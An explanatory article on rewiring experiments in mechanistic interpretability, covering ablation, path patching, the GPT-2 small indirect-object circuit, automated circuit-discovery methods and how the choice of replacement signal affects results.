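# Rewiring experiments for finding which connections a neural network depends on

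## Connections in a neural network and what it means to depend on one

In a rewiring experiment, a researcher changes a connection inside a trained neural network and measures the effect on the output. The researcher may cut the connection, replace the signal it carries, send the signal somewhere else, or add a new connection. The usual aim is to find out which parts of the network a particular behaviour depends on. Much of the vocabulary comes from biology, where researchers make similar changes to gene regulatory networks, in which proteins made by some genes switch other genes on or off.

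Most of the experiments on artificial networks concern transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They belong to a field called mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the field is needed because developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Training sets the weights, and there is no record of what each one is for.

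Experimenters have an advantage here that is rare in causal research. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, anyone who has the model knows its full causal structure, including every parameter, can read all its internal values at once and can intervene as often as they like. But experimenters don't know what the parameters mean.

### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. A further step turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. To compute the logits, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and modifies these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward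 block. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. A feed-forward block, often called an MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. A component is any part of the network that an experiment treats as one unit, such as a head, a feed-forward block or a single neuron inside such a block.

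Heads and feed-forward blocks add to the vector they work on; they never overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it equals

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{FF}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$ and $\text{FF}_k$ is the output of its feed-forward block. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" by adding its result back in. The logits are a matrix product of the final sum, so they too split into one contribution per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream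 before each reading. For a fixed input it acts roughly as a constant factor.)

This lets us treat the network as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from it to everything that reads the stream after it has written, so no arrow runs backwards. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 2 has an arrow to every head in layers 3 to 12, to every feed-forward block from layer 2 onwards, and to the output. The model has 156 heads and feed-forward blocks in total, with 11,298 arrows between them, not counting those that start at the input or end at the output. A circuit is a set of components and connections in this graph that researchers say carries out one behaviour.

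An arrow in the graph means only that a signal could pass. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works in 64 of them, so two heads can use separate directions and never interact, as Elhage and colleagues note. The choice of nodes is also open to question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons or layers. A single head can respond to several unrelated things, so cutting the connection between two heads may remove several unrelated signals at once.

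### Weights, virtual weights and signals

The word "connection" has three uses in this literature. In the narrowest, it means a single learned weight, which is one number in a matrix that training adjusts. But no learned weight in a transformer joins one head to another, because the first head's weights write to the residual stream and the second head's weights read from it.

Multiplying those two sets of weights gives the virtual weights, which are the effective strength of the link between the components. If component A writes with the matrix $W_O^A$ and component B reads with the matrix $W_I^B$, the virtual weights from A to B are $W_I^B W_O^A$. An attention head has three reading matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws from, and the value matrix determines what it takes from there. A pair of heads therefore has three links, and an experimenter can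 cut one and leave the others in place.

The signal is the vector that passes from A to B on one particular input. It is zero when A is inactive, even if the virtual weight is large, and a modest virtual weight can matter a great deal on inputs where A is very active.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that a large weight does not always carry a useful signal. It describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which has about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours the continuation "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is a side effect of squeezing many links through a small residual stream, and whenever it affects the prediction, it makes it worse. The same work found that large virtual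 weights are sometimes useful too, so size alone does not show whether a weight is useful. Earlier work on a full-scale model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had found many virtual weights whose two ends were never active together across millions of tokens. A list of strong weights is therefore a poor guide to what a network depends on, and most rewiring experiments leave the weights alone and interfere with the signals.

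### Ablation, patching and the size of an effect

Ablating a component or a connection means replacing its signal with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is somewhat arbitrary because later components may rely on the signal's average level as a constant. Many experimenters therefore substitute an average instead.

Patching replaces the signal with the value it takes when the network runs on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its internal values, then runs the Colosseum sentence with one component's output replaced by its value from the Louvre run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component's output carries information about the landmark. A component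 that registers only that the sentence is in English or concerns a location produces much the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little, whereas ablating it would remove its signal. Patching a component changes what all later components receive, while path patching limits the change to chosen connections.

The experimenter also needs to measure how much the output changes. The most common measure is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a named wrong one, here $\text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris})$. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most because it fits the way a transformer adds up its components' contributions. A component that raises the right answer's logit by 2 may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but its contribution to the logit difference stays at 2. *Towards Best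 Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends this measure, partly because it can expose components that work against the right answer. However, the difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so a patch that only damages the model may appear to repair it. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this.

McGrath and colleagues borrow two definitions from the theory of causation. Let $Y$ be the output, $Z$ a component, $z'$ the value that the experimenter gives it, and $M$ all the other components, with $m$ their values in the undisturbed run. Then

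$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z=z')) - Y,$$
$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z=z',\, M=m)) - Y.$$

The notation "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. For the total effect, everything downstream of $Z$ recomputes. For the direct effect, the experimenter holds everything else at its old value, so the change can reach the output only through the component's direct connection to it. A component that writes at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the next-word prediction, because a later head must first carry its signal to the final position.

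### Deleting a component and cutting a connection

A network with two components shows how much the choice of cut matters. Component A writes 2 to the output. Component B reads that 2 and writes minus half of it, which is −1, so the output is 1.

| Change | A sends to the output | B reads from A | B writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Delete A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut only A to B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
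| Cut only A to the output | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Deleting A lowers the output by 1, which is A's total effect. Cutting only A's direct connection to the output lowers the output by 2, which is A's direct effect. Cutting only A's connection to B raises the output by 1. The effects of the two cuts add up to the effect of deleting A (−2 + 1 = −1) because every step in this example is linear, but they need not add up in a real network.

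Someone who had only deleted A would conclude that A contributes 1 to the output. This correctly describes the effect of removing A, but it doesn't show how A is connected to the output. In a different network, A could still write 2 but reach the output only through B, which writes plus half of what it reads. The output is again 1, and deleting A again gives 0. But cutting the connection from A to B now gives 0, instead of 2 as in the first network, and there is no direct connection from A to the output to cut. Heimersheim and Nanda point out more generally that patching a whole component cannot distinguish a network where B passes A's signal on from one where B adjusts a signal that A also sends directly, but patching single paths can.

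Deleting A can also leave the output unchanged. Suppose B in the first network writes the negative of what it reads. The output is then 0 with or without A, although A adds 2 to it on every run and B subtracts 2. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure and found feed-forward blocks late in a language model that partly behave this way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call a component like B a counterweight.

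Cutting A to B can have a different effect from deleting B. In the table both would give 2, but only because B has no other input. Suppose B also adds a constant 3 to the output, regardless of A. The intact output is then 4. Cutting A to B raises it to 5, while deleting B lowers it to 2.

Real models show the same kind of divergence. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied attention heads that look up a name in the text and raise its score. They first set these heads' outputs to zero everywhere. In a separate condition, they removed the outputs only from the inputs of certain later heads, so every other component still received them. After the full deletion, a selected group of backup heads, which matter more once others are gone, contributed more to the right answer on average. After the narrower cut, their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly.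 The likelier cause of the increase is a change that reached the backup heads through other components, since losing the deleted heads' direct signal evidently did not produce it.

### Four claims about a connection

A report that a model "uses" a connection may mean any of four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the connection carries information. Researchers often test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact, such as a name or a part of speech, from the network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be recovered from those values, but later components may not use it. Barez and colleagues caution that, despite the many such findings from 2016 to 2019, it is still unclear what one can conclude from the presence of information alone.

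To say that a behaviour needs a connection is to make a claim about what happens when the connection is removed. Barez and colleagues score this need as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. In the table's two-component network, deleting A scores 1, as expected for an indispensable component. Cutting the connection from A to the output scores 2, and cutting the connection from A to B scores −1. Scores can fall outside the expected range of 0 to 1 when components oppose one another, and a negative score means that the output rises without the connection.

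Whether a connection is sufficient for a behaviour is a separate question from whether it is necessary, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If a component C responds only when both A and B are active, each is necessary for the behaviour but neither is sufficient. If C responds when either is active, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In the second case A and B are redundant, so ablating one at a time will miss both.

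"Enough" can also mean different things, depending on the test. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron, which detects the combination. If the model is given random words but the neuron is restored to its value on the original prompt, the model outputs "Prize" again. The neuron is enough by this test, but its restored value already includes the head's contribution. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the parts under study run on the real input and everything outside them takes replacement values. The neuron alone would fail this test because the head would no longer supply "Nobel". They write that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

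The remaining claim is that the connection is the normal route, meaning that it produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes. McGrath and colleagues give a toy case in which one component supplies the whole output and another stays at zero unless the first fails, in which case it supplies the same value. Deleting the first component leaves the output unchanged, so the behaviour does not need it, even though it is the normal route. Its direct effect shows up when it is removed while the second is held at zero, because the output then disappears. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility after an ablation lies with the layer that had the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensated. Explaining an ordinary prediction requires identifying the original layer, but predicting what survives damage also requires considering the compensating parts.

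### The indirect object task

Many of the experiments use the same test. A model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and has to continue it with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object, while John, who appears twice, is the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made it a standard object of study in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose it because it uses natural language and can be solved with a simple rule: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause.

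Their sentences come from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each name is a single token, so its score is a single logit. The indirect object comes first in some sentences and second in others, so a model that always picked the first name would fail on part of the set. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) labels these two patterns ABB and BAB.

The score is the logit difference between the two names, averaged over many sentences. Zero means no preference on average, and a positive score means the model favours the right name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the right name was only 49%, because it also assigned probability to other words. The logit difference leaves those words out, so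 it suits experiments on how the model chooses between the two names rather than how it predicts that a name should come next.

Researchers still use this task, though it is old and now easy. Gupta and colleagues ran it on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six chose the right name at least 99% of the time, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05 that did not rise steadily with size. The margin also depends on the prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a margin of 2.58 for the intact GPT-2 small on the paper's own sentences, a point lower than the original figure for the same model, so a half-point drop is a larger share of the margin in the newer study. An ablation can also remove much of the margin without causing any wrong answers, because the right name can remain ahead.

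## Replacing the signal on a single connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small solves the indirect object task. In this method, the experimenter changes only the signal that one component (the sender) delivers to one chosen receiver.

### How path patching works

The experiment needs two inputs. The original is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The altered sentence has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name in it appears twice. Wang and colleagues then run the model four times:

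1. They run the altered sentence and store the output of every head.
2. They run the original sentence, store the same outputs and note the logit difference between the two names.
3. They run the original sentence again, but give the sender its altered output and hold every other head at its original output. They record the input that would now reach the receiver.
4. They run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver the recorded input and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the connection.

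Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 stops the altered signal from reaching the receiver through them. Wang and colleagues let the feed-forward blocks recompute, however, so a "direct" connection in their study includes routes through those blocks.

A stricter version changes only the edge itself. The input to receiver B is a sum of earlier outputs, so the experimenter can subtract sender A's old signal and add the new one:

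$$\tilde{x}_B = x_B - a_A + \tilde{a}_A$$

Here $x_B$ is B's input on the original sentence, $a_A$ is A's output on that sentence and $\tilde{a}_A$ is A's output on the altered one. The score of the edge is the resulting change in the logit difference $L$:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = L(x \mid x_B \leftarrow \tilde{x}_B) - L(x)$$

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the edge's score is −1, which means its original signal was raising the difference in favor of the right name. A positive score means the signal was lowering it. When the receiver is a head, the experimenter can patch its query, key or value input alone. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

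### Isolating a whole path

A path runs from the input to the output, and several paths often share an edge, so patching one edge changes every path that uses it. Suppose components A1 and A2 each send 1 to component B on the original input and 0 on the altered one. B adds the two values and sends the sum both to the output and to component C, which passes it to the output unchanged.

| Change | B sends to the output | C sends to the output | Output |
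|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Patch the edge A1 to B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch the edge B to C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Patch only the path A1 to B to C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

To change only the path from A1 through B to C, the experimenter needs two copies of B. C receives a copy computed with A1's signal changed, while the output still receives the original. Patching a single edge would change more than this path, because patching the edge from A1 to B also changes what B sends directly to the output, and patching the edge from B to C also removes what A2 contributed to B.

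Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, made this copying systematic. Wherever several components read the same output, they copy the component that produced it, along with everything that feeds into it, so that each reader has its own copy. Repeating this back to the input turns the graph into a tree, in which every path starts from its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

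$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

It has four paths, and the tree version gives each one a separate input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four places hold the same value, the tree computes exactly what the network does. Changing $x_3$ alone alters only the path that runs through both layers.

The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. In GPT-2 small a path can go through any of 12 heads in a layer or skip them all, and then go through the feed-forward block or skip it. That makes 26 choices per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, even without counting positions in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test sets of paths. They name the paths that they think matter, feed the altered input to all the others and measure how far the output moves. Their score is

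$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the other paths are altered}}{\text{average change when every path is altered}}.$$

They used it to test the standard account of induction, which is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with this ability predicts "athan". In the standard account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses these marks to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

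The standard account of induction heads describes a real mechanism, but in a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks, its paths explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads did. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added paths through first-layer heads that attend to the token they are already on, the figure rose to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three preceding tokens brought it to 55.2%. The largest remaining errors were on words that had appeared before, which suggested that one of the heads also repeats words likely to recur, whatever precedes them. Adding the paths for that second function raised the figure to 73.5%.

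A high score shows that the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but the set may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority of these components explains 100% of the behaviour, even though the network also uses the rest.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

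Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first tested every head as a sender to the output, then tested earlier heads as senders to the heads they had just found, and so on. The table lists the main links. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Receiver | Main senders | Name for the senders |
|---|---|---|
| Output, at the last word | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover heads |
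| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads |

The duplicate token heads and induction heads act first. At the second "John", they detect that the name has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads then move this information to the last word of the prompt, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

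Path patching showed that the links matter, but Wang and colleagues needed other tests to find out what the heads do. To check whether the name movers copy names in general, they passed names through the heads' weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had strong direct connections to the output, but patching those connections raised the logit difference. These heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

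For the next link, they patched the connections from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries at once. The name movers then paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". To find out what information these connections carry, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name, its position or both had changed. The following formula fits the resulting logit differences with an average error of 7% of the original score:

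$$L \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

The position signal $p$ is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal $t$ is 1 when it is correct, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model scored "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored "Mary" above "John".

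The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that the same change to the S-inhibition heads had caused. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the logit difference was still 87% of the original. They also used the circuit to predict that repeating "Mary" as well would cause more errors if the model relies on detecting the repeated name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John"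 lowered it to 0.4%.

The circuit is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some that left the circuit's logit difference and the model's up to 3.09 apart. Components outside the circuit can therefore perform much of the task when those heads are removed. The circuit also includes only attention heads. The model can still do the task when any one feed-forward block other than the first is removed, but it fails when all the later blocks are removed together.

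### A copying route that appears early in training

This circuit comes from a fully trained model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies the same task in Pythia models during training and finds a period when the models prefer the wrong name. At the worst point, within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name in only 31.7% of prompts. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout this period.

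Dahiya and Blondin suspected that a group of heads copied the repeated name to the output. To test this, they replaced the value vectors that these heads draw from the first "John" with vectors from a sentence that had the other name in that place. The heads still attended to the same positions, and the second "John" stayed the same, so the only change was in the content the heads received from the first "John".

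If the heads copy names, their output should now favour the new name, and it did in every model tested. The researchers measured the right name's lead over the stronger of two other names, the repeated one and an unrelated one. The swap increased this lead by 0.97 logits in the model with 160 million parameters, 0.60 in the one with 410 million and 0.21 in the one with 1 billion. This is better evidence of copying than a simple ablation, which would show that the heads favour "John" but not that they take the name from that place in the sentence.

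The models recover when another head begins to lower the repeated name's logit. In the smallest of the three models, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the worst point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences in the smallest model, 68% in the middle one and 41% in the largest. The route that copies names therefore forms before the one that corrects it, and a researcher who tested only the finished model would not see that the copying had once produced wrong answers.

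### Automated searches

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many runs and many decisions about which effects are large enough to follow. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (*APP*, 2025) used a fixed rule for these decisions. A sender joins the circuit if the size of its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, and it then becomes a receiver in the next round. To save time, they first discarded heads whose activity and weights suggested little importance for the task. This shrank the search by 56% on average and cut the running time of path patching by 60 to 93%. Without path patching, this first step left circuits that were too large.

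Other searches score or remove edges directly. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), introduced by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, is a greedy search that patches one edge at a time and permanently removes it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The result can depend on the order of the tests, because a redundant edge appears dispensable only while the edge that duplicates it remains. The search also needs at least one run per edge. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges when the input and output count as nodes, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million.

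Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference changes as an input changes slightly. The estimated score of an edge is the change in the sender's signal multiplied by the gradient at the receiver:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} \approx (\tilde{a}_A - a_A)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_B}$$

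Running the network once on each input gives the change in every sender's signal, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient at every receiver. Scoring an edge then only requires multiplying its sender's change by its receiver's gradient, so the number of runs does not depend on the number of edges. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores.

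The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line as the old signal turns into the new one, which is often untrue. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact scores in a small model that completes code documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact scores ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks the method was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Ranking the important edges near the top may be enough to recover a circuit, even if their scores are wrong.

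A common refinement, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), measures the gradient at several points between the original and altered inputs and averages the results. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers often use the estimates only to rank edges, then confirm the top ones by actual patching or ablation. Syed and colleagues had similarly recommended running EAP first, then ACDC on the edges that remain.

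All these scores consider one edge at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose the edges together. They give each edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1, called a mask, which sets the mixture of old and new signal that the receiver gets:

$$x_B = \sum_A \Big( z_{AB}\, a_A + (1 - z_{AB})\, \tilde{a}_A \Big)$$

An edge carries its original signal when its mask $z$ is 1 and the altered signal when $z$ is 0. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. It rewards masks that keep the output close to the full model's and penalises those that keep too many edges. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. The method needs a lot of memory because every receiver needs its own mixture and the program has to store all the earlier outputs separately.

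On a version of the indirect object task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than those from the next-best method at the same faithfulness (closeness to the full model's output). It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, where a circuit with 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,550, matched the full model on a logic task. Bhaskar and colleagues found one such circuit for prompts that give instructions and another for prompts that give examples. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in partly the same way.

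Most automated searches also add up an edge's scores over all positions in the text. This can hide an edge that helps at one word and harms at another, because the scores cancel out. It can also overestimate an edge with small effects everywhere, ranking it above one with a large effect at a single word. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of sentences changed 3.9%. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

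Their method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that run between positions. Because sentences differ in length, the researchers label stretches of text by their role, so "War" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject of a sentence. On a task where the model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, they reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

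### How the searches compare

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested their methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, faithfulness is

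$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component patched. A circuit that reproduces the full model's logit difference scores 1.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It is higher when a method finds the edges that help the model reach the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. It is lower, and therefore better, when the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour closely, including the parts that work against the right answer.

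Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) later added a method called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. The table gives scores on the indirect object task for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters). The CMD scores come from Mueller and colleagues, and the CPR scores come from Edin and colleagues.

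| Method | Cost | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of each edge | One run per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | Two runs and a backward pass | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Grows with the number of steps, here five | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | Training, with high memory use | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
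| GIM | One modified backward pass | – | – | 2.24 | 2.02 |

On GPT-2 small, the estimate that takes the least compute comes within 0.01 of exact patching on CMD. On Qwen, exact patching does much worse than the estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. A more basic limitation is that exact patching measures the effect of removing each edge alone, while a circuit leaves out thousands at once. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues did not score ACDC or Edge Pruning, so the table's only learned mask is a related method, Uniform Gradient Sampling.

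GIM is designed for cases in which several edges matter jointly. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention between positions. If two positions carry the same information and each gets half the attention, lowering the score of one moves attention to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient misses the effect too. With $s_j$ for the attention paid to position $j$, $a_j$ for the score that determines it and $g_j$ for the effect of that attention on the output $z$,

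$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

When the positions that receive attention have equal effects, the gradient vanishes, even though lowering all their attention scores together would change the output. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they checked. During the backward pass, GIM spreads attention more evenly, which brings in positions with different effects and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also treats the normalisation step as a constant and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input.

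GIM's average CPR over all tasks and models was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for random edges. A CPR above 1 means the circuits typically had a larger logit difference than the full model, because they left out components that oppose the right answer. GIM is therefore better at separating helpful edges from harmful ones. On CMD, which measures how closely the circuits resemble the model, it only matched EAP-IG.

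### Cutting edges to remove a behaviour

Whereas a circuit search looks for edges that are enough to produce a behaviour, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, looked for a small set of edges whose removal would stop a behaviour. They wanted GPT-2 small to produce less toxic text, such as insults and swearing. Like Bhaskar and colleagues, they trained a mask over the edges, but they trained it to make the model worse at predicting toxic posts from the internet forum 4chan while keeping it good at ordinary text and cutting as few edges as possible.

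Li and colleagues ended up cutting 12 of the model's 11,611 edges. They set the signals on these edges to zero in every later run and left the model's weights unchanged. In a second version, they cut 84 edges, using average signals instead of zeros. They compared both versions with fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further. In the table, toxicity is a classifier's score from 0 to 1. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower loss is better for ordinary text.

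| Model | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 | 4.954 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 | 5.027 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 | 4.895 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 | 11.817 |

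Cutting the 12 edges had small side effects. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.016, or by 0.006 when that text followed a toxic passage. Fine-tuning removed almost all the toxicity but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage.

Cutting the 12 edges in GPT-2 small lowered the average toxicity score by 40% on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies, but the score was still 0.567. The model could also still predict toxic text nearly as well as before. With 84 edges cut, it predicted such text slightly better than before, although training had aimed to make it worse. The 12 edges therefore affect how often the model writes toxic text, but most of its ability to predict such text doesn't depend on them.

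## How the replacement signal changes the result

When Li and colleagues cut an edge, they replaced its signal with zeros or averages, and the receiving component still used the replacement in its computation. The result of a cut therefore depends partly on which replacement the experimenter chooses.

### What each replacement removes

Suppose component A sends component B the signal $5 + s$. The 5 is the same for every sentence, while $s$ is 1 when the right name comes first and −1 when it comes second. B subtracts 5 and writes $s$ to the output. The table shows how replacing the signal changes the result on a sentence where the right name comes first, assuming it comes first in half of all sentences and second in the other half.

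| Replacement | Signal to B | Output | What the replacement removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | Nothing |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | The constant level and all information about the sentence |
| Average over many sentences | 5 | 0 | Whatever varies between sentences |
| Value from a random sentence | 6 or 4 | 1 or −1 | The same, but another sentence's information takes its place |
| Value from a matched sentence with the names swapped | 4 | −1 | Only what differs between the two sentences |
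| Constant that minimises the error | 5 | 0 | All information about the sentence, with the least damage |
| Original signal plus noise | 6 + noise | 1 + noise | Some of the information, depending on the amount of noise |

Here the best constant is the average (taking squared error as the measure), but the two usually differ in a real network.

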